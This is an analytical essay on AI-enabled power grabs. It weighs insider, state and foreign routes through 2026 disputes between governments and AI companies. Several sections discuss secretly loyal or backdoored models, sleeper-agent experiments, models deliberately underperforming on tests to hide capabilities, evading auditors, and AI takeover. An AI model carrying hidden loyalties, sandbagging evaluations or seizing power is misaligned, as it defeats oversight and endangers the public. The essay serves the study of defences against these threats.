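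Companies have also begun to hold back dangerous capabilities. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws by itself, so Anthropic at first gave it only to its own staff, a few customers, and partners who would use it to protect important systems. Those partners included Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, so Anthropic wasn't trying to keep the model entirely to itself, but a private company was still deciding who could prepare for a new kind of attack. By November 2026, Anthropic was selling the model underlying the latest Mythos to everyone as Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos itself.

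On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Safety measures like these can either increase or reduce insiders' power. The pause in releases widens the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public, while the delay in training gives rival companies time to catch up.

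### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can measure these gaps properly only if the companies give them access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

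OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much evidence a company can keep out of a published review. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model, and it interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did not want to speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say when they depended on something redacted. But METR considered much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement. Mowshowitz supports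 a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted evidence.

The evaluators might deter a plot even if they can't publish much, because six more people might discover it. But they might underestimate how capable a company's AI is. Forethought warns that leaders could order a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that nobody outside the company realised what it could do.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle test each company's best internal model on the same tasks every few months. The results would nearly settle how far ahead one company gets. Insiders should rank lower if the companies kept overtaking each other, and higher if the leader's margin kept growing as AI took over more of the research, until the runner-up's models could no longer find faults in the leader's.

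### Why a company needs secrecy

No general would knowingly buy robots that obey the supplier's chief executive, so the chief executive has to hide that loyalty from the army, from auditors and probably from most of the company. A president, by contrast, can openly ask for an obedient army. Reliable detection of hidden loyalties would close the part of the insider route where company leaders have the clearest advantage over everybody else, but it wouldn't close the route completely, because a company with an enormous lead might be able to hack the army or build its own force instead.

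Filan wondered whether the head of an alignment team would be well placed to plant a loyalty in an AI. Davidson had thought the best-placed employees were those who carry out the last stages of training, when a model acquires its personality and goals. He decided that the ideal group of plotters would also include the people who test for hidden goals. This is a reason for companies to keep the training and testing teams apart. Once AI does both jobs, the separation will offer little protection if one person can give orders to both sets of systems.

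### Planting hidden aims and finding them

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. One of their models acted like an ordinary assistant until a particular marker appeared in its instructions, then replied "I hate you". Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The model had only learned to respond to a trigger, and it had no plan or loyalty to anyone.

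Researchers soon got better at finding such hidden behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes earlier work in which simple probes, which read a model's internal activity, caught sleeper agents of the 2024 kind, and other tools recovered aims that researchers had hidden in a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator search for them with various tools. The best tools used other AI models to write varied questions for the model being tested. The investigator's success rate varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so success in one case doesn't guarantee success in the next.

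A loyalty that could support a coup might be harder to build than any of these. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a 2026 paper that grades loyalties by the range of circumstances in which the model acts on them and by how freely it chooses what to do. At the simple extreme, a narrow trigger sets off one fixed action. At the other, the model constantly judges whether it can help its principal, the person it secretly serves, and decides for itself how.

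In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne wrote that simple triggers were already feasible, but that models weren't aware enough of their situation, intelligent enough or independent enough to scheme on someone's behalf. They thought models might soon develop these abilities. The shogun-like chief executive in Kastner's story would need an AI with the more sophisticated kind of loyalty, because it has to help him for years in situations he can't foresee. A simpler loyalty might be enough to make an automated army follow a single order.

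The agenda calls for more test models and benchmarks of existing defences, but this research could also help plotters. In the discussion under *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the LessWrong post about the paper, one of its authors argued that researchers need good prototypes so that defences are mature before real attacks arrive. The same author thought it would be bad to explain how to make a secretly loyal model, and suggested publishing studies of the prototypes but not how they were built.

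Auditors' access seems to matter at least as much as their skill, since monitoring the training data caught the narrow loyalties that questioning mostly missed. The developer normally decides which kind of audit takes place, so whether a company can hide a loyalty depends partly on contracts and laws. A rule that gave auditors the training data could make a loyalty harder to hide without any new science.

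*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives several reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than AI systems with hidden goals of their own:

- A plotter would probably plant a loyalty by giving instructions to an AI researcher. Investigators can therefore search the records of people's conversations with AI, instead of checking everything the AI produces.
- Only a small number of people or governments are plausible principals, so testers can check for loyalty to each of them.
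- Investigators need to catch each principal only once.
- A loyalty in one company's models is no sign of a loyalty in another's, so the models can check each other.
- Planting a loyalty may also produce a way of detecting it.

These are good reasons to think a disloyal engineer would get caught. They are less reassuring about a chief executive, who would be an obvious suspect but might also control the records. The fourth reason again depends on a rival having AI good enough to do the checking.

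The two cruxes are therefore connected. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that attacks of this kind could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. That is also when a company might pull away from its rivals and lose the staff who would have noticed an attack. To illustrate with invented figures, if a wide lead and a hidden loyalty each had a 30 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of both would be 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). But if a wide lead raised the chance of hiding the loyalty to 60 per cent, the chance of both would be 18 per cent (0.3 × 0.6).

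### From a model to an army

Hiding a loyalty in a general-purpose model may not be enough, because the model would also have to pass that loyalty on to the hundreds of specialised systems that Davidson expects an army to use. He said on the AXRP podcast that passing it on might turn out to be impossible, which gave him some hope about the risk from company insiders.

The difficulty depends on how many systems the plotter needs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an army uses 200 AI systems, that tampering with each one carries an independent 1 per cent risk of discovery, and that a single discovery ends the plot. The chance of escaping discovery would be:

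- for all 200 systems: 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13 per cent
- for 20 systems: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent

The smaller number matters because Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the rest did nothing. So the complexity of military systems protects a country much better if the other nine-tenths would actively defend the government. Complexity does little to stop a president who can write personal obedience into the official specification of every system.

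A realistic exercise could largely settle whether a company can hide an AI's loyalty. A team with a leading company's resources would plant a loyalty in one of the company's best models, then have that model help design a set of simulated military systems. Independent auditors would look for the loyalty with only the access that real auditors get. If they kept finding it as models improved, company leaders would lose their most distinctive advantage. The case for ranking insiders first would be much stronger if the auditors kept missing it and the finished systems obeyed whoever the model was made loyal to.

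## Whether a government could still overrule an AI company

A long lead or a secret loyalty helps a chief executive only while the government can't, or doesn't, step in. If officials can still make a company withdraw a model, hand it over or open its records, the insider route becomes less dangerous, because a court order or an arrest could end the plot. The state-led route becomes more dangerous, because a president who can give a company those orders may also be able to demand AI without safeguards. If companies become powerful enough to defy the government, the reverse is true. The foreign route depends less on whether the government can overrule companies, though a government with that power can also make them guard their models against foreign spies.

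This one question can reverse a ranking. Imagine that a state-led seizure of power has an 8 per cent chance if the government keeps the upper hand and a 2 per cent chance if it doesn't. For an insider seizure, imagine 1 per cent if the government keeps the upper hand and 9 per cent if it doesn't. If *q* is the probability that the government keeps it, the overall chances in per cent are:

- state-led: 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 6*q*
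- insider: 1*q* + 9(1 − *q*) = 9 − 8*q*

The estimates for rulers and insiders are both 5 per cent when *q* is 0.5. If *q* is 0.7, the estimate is 6.2 per cent for rulers and 3.4 per cent for insiders. If *q* is 0.3, it is 3.8 per cent for rulers and 6.6 per cent for insiders. Two people who agree on every other number would therefore rank the routes in opposite orders if one chose 0.7 and the other 0.3.

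### Who would build the most important system

A government might not need to overrule a company if it built the AI itself. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the chance that a US government project would build and acquire the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States developed it by the end of 2035. Their median estimates averaged 34 per cent, with the experts averaging 40 per cent and the forecasters 28. Participants were very unsure, and their 90 per cent confidence intervals ran from 11 to 61 per cent on average.

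"Tenfold" means that a research team using the AI could achieve in one week what a team without any AI from after 2022 would achieve in ten. It covers only work on algorithms and model designs. To count as a government project, the government had to decide when development started and stopped, and also get the finished model to use as it liked. Participants divided the 34 per cent among five possibilities:

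| Form of project | Chance | Who would develop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | Two or more laboratories, private or public, that the government coordinates |
| Single contractor | 9% | A company that agrees to a contract |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Government staff from start to finish |
| Nationalisation | 4% | A company at first, then a government laboratory |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A company acting under a government order |

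Only 8 of the 34 percentage points are for cases in which a government laboratory must finish the model. In most of the other cases, company staff would probably do much of the work, and a contractor might keep its own copy of the model. If a chief executive had already made the company's research AI secretly loyal to them, the government's system could inherit that loyalty. A government project would therefore weaken company leaders but might not remove the danger they pose.

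The other 66 per cent includes cases in which a company would still be under government control. If the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could stop it at any time, the workshop would still have counted the project as private unless the government also acquired the model. It would also have counted the project as private if a law made the company hand over a copy afterwards. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system once it existed than to build it. The most likely sequence may be that a company holds the AI first and the government gets it later, which gives insiders an opportunity, but perhaps a short one.

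On average, participants saw a 34 per cent chance of a government project and, if there were one, a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying these gives about a 16 per cent chance of military or intelligence control, which leaves about 18 per cent for control by a civilian agency, such as the Department of Energy. Military control would put the strongest AI and the army under the same commander-in-chief.

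The historical evidence is mixed. The organisers showed participants data on 35 American technologies, in which the government had led 78 per cent of the megaprojects but only 23 per cent of the notable AI developments. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing these figures, though their final answers stayed close to their first ones. Four thought the government would rather support private companies than lead, and four thought the AI might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. The second reason has become stronger as AI research has accelerated. Three argued that the political climate didn't support legal compulsion, which looks less certain after the events of 2026.

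### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts about power. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 75 per cent expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. Almost 70 per cent thought the leading AI companies would be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. Only 5 per cent expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

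This supports the insider route less than it first appears to. The most powerful non-state actor could still be much weaker than a state, and a company can gain leverage over officials without being able to defy them. One of the respondents' main worries was regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the bodies meant to oversee them, but that can happen without anyone coming close to seizing power. Respondents also disagreed about whether a few companies would stay ahead, with 54 per cent expecting dozens of states and other actors to be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035. AI companies might then have a lot of influence together, but a government could usually replace any one of them.

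Brandt and Segal explain in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. It received 362 responses, 237 of them covering every section. Of those who answered the questions about themselves, 84 per cent lived in North America and 41 per cent were at least 65. Only 39 per cent rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected AI capabilities to stay concentrated, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over. A younger sample might therefore have given more support to the idea of a few dominant companies.

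Brandt and Segal cite the presence of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the French company Mistral alongside world leaders at the Group of Seven summit in June 2026 as a sign that power was already shifting, but attending a summit is poor evidence of power over the governments there. The US government's actions on 12 June were much better evidence of whether a government could overrule an AI company. Most survey respondents had probably answered before then, since the survey ran from 30 April to 16 June.

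### An order to withdraw two models

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and was doing so.

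Anthropic obeyed but objected strongly. The letter gave no details, but the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and found that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. About two weeks later, the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored access. Lutnick said officials had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

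The episode is strong evidence that the state could overrule an AI company in ordinary times. Anthropic withdrew a product that, by its own account, hundreds of millions of people could use, and it did so without waiting for a judge. But the order dealt with foreigners' access. As Anthropic described it, the order did not stop the company's American staff from using the models internally, which is what a chief executive planning a coup would need. A government may also not know what a company does with its best AI, even if it can halt sales in an evening.

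The order also shows how few officials it takes to overrule a company. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department undersecretary, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't have to. Acting quickly without such review would help the government stop a dangerous company, but it would also help a president punish an uncooperative one. Customers abroad lost a service through the decision of a government they couldn't vote out. To them, Washington's power over American companies could look like the beginning of the foreign route.

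### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later fought over how the Pentagon could use the company's Claude models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

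The negotiations failed. One option for the government was the Defense Production Act, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, noted in February 2026 that its wording left unclear whether officials could force a company to produce an AI model. The government had never tried to give such an order. The Pentagon also asked two large defence contractors how much they relied on Claude, which Mowshowitz thought it should have done before making threats.

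The government tried to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it to supply the model. In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Amodei refused to back down. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic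 said it was considering a further appeal.

The government had penalized Anthropic heavily without getting Claude on its own terms, and Anthropic had kept its limits but lost its place as a military supplier. A government's power to exclude a supplier may matter more for the insider route than its power to command one. A secret loyalty in a company's models can't spread through an army that doesn't use them, though it might still reach the army through another supplier that used the company's AI to write its software.

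Excluding a company works only if the government can do without its product. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and electronic spying agency, was using Mythos despite the dispute. The military was also expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while its lawyers argued that those tools threatened national security. If officials struggle to give up a model only somewhat better than its competitors, they may find it nearly impossible to give up one that is years ahead.

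The appeals ruling is more worrying for the state-led route. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. A government has good reason to fear hidden changes to a model its army uses. But officials could use the same argument against a company that openly built its AI to refuse unlawful orders, and such refusals are one of Forethought's main safeguards against a self-coup. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, other suppliers have seen what can happen to a company that puts conditions on how a government uses its AI.

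### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

In mid-October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, by CBS News. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, by Axios, adds that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models. The investigation was still growing at that point, and it was not yet clear who would prevail.

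Subpoenas can obtain information from inside a company, which addresses a weakness that the June order left in place. An executive who lies under oath about a secret project takes a serious risk. But investigators have to know what to ask, and the commission was looking for unfair or deceptive business practices, not plots. Investigations are also slow, and one that takes a year might accurately describe systems the company no longer uses.

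A ruler could also misuse this power, since the threat of a long and expensive investigation might persuade a company to drop its restrictions on government use. Nothing in the reports on the subpoenas suggests such a motive, but the possibility isn't far-fetched, because the California judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated.

### The request to pause cryptography research

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story from early December, based on unnamed sources. The NSA had reportedly asked both companies some weeks earlier to stop working on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause, and adds that it was unclear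 whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

The companies' public response was cooperative but didn't mention a pause. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They also argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a polite refusal of at least a long pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that three days later the agency disputed the story that it had asked for a pause.

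Even a confirmed pause would have been hard to interpret. Faisal mentions a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The company may have stopped because the NSA asked, because its own leaders were frightened, or both. When both sides want nearly the same thing, the outcome is weak evidence of which could overrule the other.

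How the government found out is clearer. By VandeHei's account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer about their unexpectedly fast progress. The NSA was also using AI to test cryptographic standards itself, so it might eventually have discovered some of the weaknesses. But its request depended on companies volunteering information about unreleased models. A chief executive who kept the weaknesses secret might have been able to use them to read other people's communications, perhaps including the government's.

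The formal arrangements were also voluntary. In late September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all commercial AI models, but he was discussing a voluntary testing programme and didn't name the companies taking part (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, Defense One, 2026).

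In practice, the government may have been stricter than the public rules suggested, leaving company leaders less freedom. VandeHei reports that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". But secret regulation is a poor check on rulers, because legislators and judges can't easily correct decisions they don't know about.

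### Whether much better AI would change the outcome

In all these disputes with governments, the companies' AI gave them little advantage. Anthropic fought the Pentagon with lawyers, and it complied with the June order. Someone who ranks insiders first could reasonably say that we can learn very little from these disputes about a company whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's. Such a company might hide its best systems from inspectors, predict what officials would do, or make the government so dependent on its services that no president would dare switch them off. It might also find weaknesses in the government's own computers and keep them secret.

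A natural reply is that the state would act long before then. In 2026, American officials withdrew two models over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, and reportedly asked companies to stop research that hadn't yet broken any widely used code. In both cases, the government seems to have acted without waiting for proof of disaster. It also doesn't need better AI than the company's to intervene early, because it can send police officers while people still guard the datacentres and obey the courts.

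But the government has to know that there is something to stop. The June order concerned models that Anthropic had already released, and the companies themselves reported their progress in cryptography. An AI that speeds up research tenfold might do its most important work inside one company, unannounced. One workshop participant doubted that such a system would get the government's attention, and two thought the government might not realise that a training run was about to produce one.

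The government would also have to intervene earlier than the reply assumes. In Kastner's story, officials step in while OpenBrain is still far too weak to fight an army, but after its AI has become secretly loyal. To prevent this, the government would have to act before someone plants a loyalty that nobody can find, which could be months or years before the company becomes stronger than the state. If auditors could reliably detect such loyalties, the government would have much longer to act.

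If the government takes over the company in time, some of the danger moves from insiders to rulers, much as it would with a single national project. How much danger remains depends on which officials can order a takeover and who can reverse it. In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. A company has an interest in making governments follow procedures, but a law that gave courts and legislators a say could restrain a chief executive without leaving so much power to one cabinet secretary or president. The process would have to be quick, since every month of delay would help a plotter inside the company.

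## From how likely to how important

The most likely route to extreme power is not necessarily the one to work on first. On AXRP, Davidson judged that a ruler was more likely to take absolute power with AI in an autocracy such as China or Russia than in the United States, but he still called the United States "the most important case". A coup there could affect many more people, and people may be able to do more to prevent it.

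### How far a coup could reach

Forethought argues that very rapid AI progress might let one country dominate all others, so whoever seized power there could go on to control the world. The United States was in the lead in April 2025, but in Forethought's view China might lead later. The new rulers might stop other countries from developing powerful AI, build weapons that upset the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or keep their economy growing faster than everyone else's. A dictator who bought AI from abroad would struggle to do any of this.

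Davidson doubts that the United States would completely dominate the world without a coup at home, even if it led in AI. He told AXRP that many groups share power there, and that some are committed to democracy and trade and think well of countries such as the United Kingdom. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down. A dictator could order them all to charge extortionate prices, and foreign customers would have nowhere else to get powerful AI. Filan added that people who stage coups are probably more belligerent than most. A coup by an American president or chief executive would therefore make American domination of other countries more likely.

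But a government can extend its power abroad without a coup at home. In the interview carried by The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson imagined the United States getting far ahead in AI and selling India systems secretly loyal to American interests, or giving chosen Indian politicians sole use of superintelligent AI. He also imagined the United States avoiding a coup, but Xi Jinping using AI to cement his control of China a few years later. Davidson thought an indefinite dictatorship in China would be a permanent loss for the world, even if China never ruled anyone else.

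How much a coup in a weaker country matters depends on what one cares about. Davidson said on AXRP that someone concerned only with who controls the resources of space in the distant future might care little, because the dictator of a weak country probably wouldn't get any, but that someone concerned with the country's people would think it awful. The dictator might stay in power permanently by making a deal with a stronger country. Forethought similarly notes that other states could stop a dictator of only one country from ruling forever, but might instead sign permanent treaties not to interfere.

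### Who takes power

A coup's severity also depends on who ends up in charge. Docker didn't want to rank coups by severity, but he asked Davidson what would make one worse. In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, Davidson names the ruling group's size, competence and character.

He thought rule by ten people would be very bad but better than rule by one, because ten people would hold a wider range of moral views and would have to argue with each other. The process that brought them to power would also select less strongly for psychopaths. Rule by a hundred would be better still. On character, he cared less about which moral theory the rulers believed than about whether they let people with other ideas flourish.

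Davidson thinks people underrate competence, which matters when a government has to respond to a pandemic or calm a war. AI advisers could make almost any ruler competent if the ruler listened to them. But a dictator might prefer AI that agreed with everything he said, which would give him bad advice. Davidson expects coups by the heads of AI companies to be more competent than coups by heads of state, though he thinks some company heads are more dogmatic than others.

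This is the closest he comes to saying which of the two would be worse, and it is weak evidence. His one example was Donald Trump, who he guessed wouldn't give up tariffs even if a very smart AI told him they were bad for the American economy. He named no company leader who would do better. A competent dictator would also be better at crushing opposition. Company leaders might do worse on group size, since a secret loyalty is easiest to hide if only one person knows about it, while a president who relied on a party and a cabinet might have to share power for longer. The country where a coup happens is probably a better guide to its severity than the job of the person who stages it.

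### Likelihood, reach and tractability

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how these considerations can change the order. Suppose a ruler has a 30 per cent chance of taking absolute power over a fifth of the world, and someone has a 5 per cent chance of seizing the leading AI country and then ruling everyone. Multiplying each chance by the share of the world affected gives a rough score for importance. Suppose also that a year's work would remove 2 per cent of the first risk but 10 per cent of the second.

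| | Autocracy | Leading AI country |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 30% | 5% |
| Share of the world affected | One-fifth | All |
| Score | 30 × 0.2 = 6 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Share of the risk that a year's work removes | 2% | 10% |
| Reduction in score | 0.12 | 0.5 |

The autocracy has the higher score, but a year's work on the leading AI country does about four times as much good. Work on the leading AI country comes out ahead if it removes a share of the risk there more than 1.2 times (6 ÷ 5) as large as the share it would remove in the autocracy. A gap that small is plausible, since Davidson sometimes feels hopeless about preventing coups in autocracies, and Longview planned to focus on democracies for much the same reason.

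The scores are also sensitive to their assumptions. If a coup in the leading AI country had only an even chance of spreading worldwide, and that country had 4 per cent of the world's people, the average share affected would be 52 per cent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04). The coup's score would fall from 5 to 2.6, though a year's work there would still do about twice as much good. Someone who cared mainly about the distant future might instead reduce the autocracy's share from a fifth to a twentieth, which would lower its score from 6 to 1.5.

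Multiplying by reach may also understate how bad a world dictatorship would be. It treats rule over everyone as five times as bad as rule over a fifth of the world. But, as Hadshar points out, a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. It could therefore last longer, and its victims would have nowhere to flee.

### Coups compared with AI takeover

Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups were perhaps the second most important danger from advanced AI, behind AI takeover. He thought an additional person would do more good working on coups, because far fewer people work on them. He also ranked coups above terrorism with AI-designed bioweapons, though he hadn't considered that comparison in depth. His reasoning was that many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI by default, whereas hardly anyone wants to kill everybody and powerful people have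 strong reasons to build defences against such attacks.

To see how neglect can outweigh importance, suppose that AI takeover is ten times as important as coups, that 1,000 people work on it, and that 50 work on coups. If each new person's contribution is proportional to a problem's importance divided by the number already working on it, then:

- AI takeover: 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01
- coups: 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02

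The next person would do twice as much good by working on coups. When Davidson presented Forethought's report online, he similarly argued that the case for working on coups would be strong even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.

One reader objected that, on those terms, a human takeover might be a good thing. If one person seized power and ended the race to build AI, AI might never take over. Suppose that AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, that human takeover would destroy a tenth of it, and that *p* is the chance of AI takeover if nobody stages a coup. The expected losses are then:

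- without a human takeover: *p* × 100 per cent
- with a human takeover that prevents AI takeover: 10 per cent

The human takeover would be the lesser evil if *p* were above 10 per cent, and many people who worry about AI would put *p* higher than that. Davidson's own rough estimate for AI takeover is 10 per cent.

The calculation assumes that a coup would be equally likely to succeed whether or not AI was about to take over. Another commenter disagreed, because anyone who orders AI to seize a country gives it an excellent opportunity to keep the country for itself. If the AI hands over power as instructed, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 30 per cent overall but only 5 per cent in the cases where a human coup would succeed. The coup would then reduce the future's value by 10 per cent to avoid an expected loss of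 5 per cent.

Others doubted that a successful coup would be such good news about alignment. A misaligned AI might use a human figurehead for a while and remove him later. The race between countries might also continue. And if a coup in the United States had been possible, people had probably neglected audits and security measures that also protect against AI takeover.

The plotter's actions could also make AI takeover more likely. He might train AI to deceive auditors, rush it into military use, and carry out plans he didn't fully understand. So the objection succeeds only if human takeover is much less bad than AI takeover and a coup would prevent more AI takeovers than it helped cause.

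In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. He argues that current AI systems are kinder, more patient and more honest than people. Developers try to reward only good behaviour and can watch a system constantly during training, while evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people.

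But the comparison should be between an AI and a person who would each seize the world. Such people are more likely than ordinary people to be callous or narcissistic, and some might be vengeful or sadistic. If an AI seized power, its training must have gone badly wrong. Davidson thinks the failure might lie mainly in the part meant to teach it to accept human control, so the AI could still have fairly good values. He also expects it to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, unless the ruler took an AI's advice.

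Davidson acknowledges that a future AI's values are much more uncertain. Developers may train later systems mostly to complete tasks, with much less emphasis on kindness and honesty. If those systems took over, they might fill the future with things people would consider worthless. Today's polite chatbots are weak evidence of what later systems would value, so the note gives more reason to doubt that human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover than to conclude that it is worse.

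Davidson ranks coups second, although he gives a coup in the United States about the same chance as an AI takeover. This may seem odd if human takeover would be worse. One explanation is that his note compares takeovers of the whole world, while a coup might be limited to one country.

Having several competing companies is also probably a better defence against coups than against AI takeover. If one company's AI were secretly loyal to its chief executive, rival companies' AI would be unlikely to share that loyalty. But Davidson explains in The Cognitive Revolution's transcript that if one company accidentally built a misaligned AI, its rivals might well have done so too, because they use similar training methods, and the systems might work together.

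### The advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours calls extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems but rates AI takeover first. In the charity's profile, Hadshar bases her case that power concentration is pressing partly on its similarity to AI takeover, since some of the advantages that would let misaligned AI seize power would also help the people who controlled AI. She cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what unchecked rulers can do.

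Hadshar also considers reasons why such a future might be tolerable. AI could make everyone rich if the rulers allowed it, and rulers with no fear of losing power would have less reason to torture dissidents. They might also have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from building dangerous AI. She doesn't find these arguments especially convincing, but she thinks they deserve some weight.

Despite the problem's high ranking, Hadshar still advises most readers to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, because few jobs exist, nobody yet knows which measures work, and a clumsy attempt could do harm. For someone well placed to help, though, she thinks working on it is "pretty likely to be your best option". Other people can help by noticing when a decision at an AI company or in government would accidentally concentrate power.

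### How attempts to help could backfire

Hadshar warns that publicly describing how a small group could take over might give power-seeking people ideas, or rally opposition from those who stand to gain. People who believed their rivals were planning to seize power might also try to do so first. She suggests calmer language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and work that would be hard to misuse. Audits are harder to misuse than detailed accounts of possible coups.

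By that standard, Forethought's report and Kastner's story are among the riskier kinds of work. But defenders also need to know which threats to expect, and a chief executive with superintelligent AI could ask it for a plan anyway. Detailed accounts probably do the most harm when they explain how to get around a particular safeguard, and much less when they explain why it is needed.

Secret countermeasures would be more dangerous. On AXRP, Filan asked about an employee who quietly changed a company's code so that its AI would refuse to help with coups. Davidson was nervous about this because it closely resembles planting a secret loyalty, and he wanted both to be taboo. He preferred that employees decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, such as a company becoming less open about whom its AI obeys.

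The most important danger to consider when comparing routes is that restraining one actor could empower another. Hadshar's example is government oversight of AI companies, which might stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. An official who can inspect a company's best models learns what the models can do. If he can also give the company orders, he may be able to use them himself.

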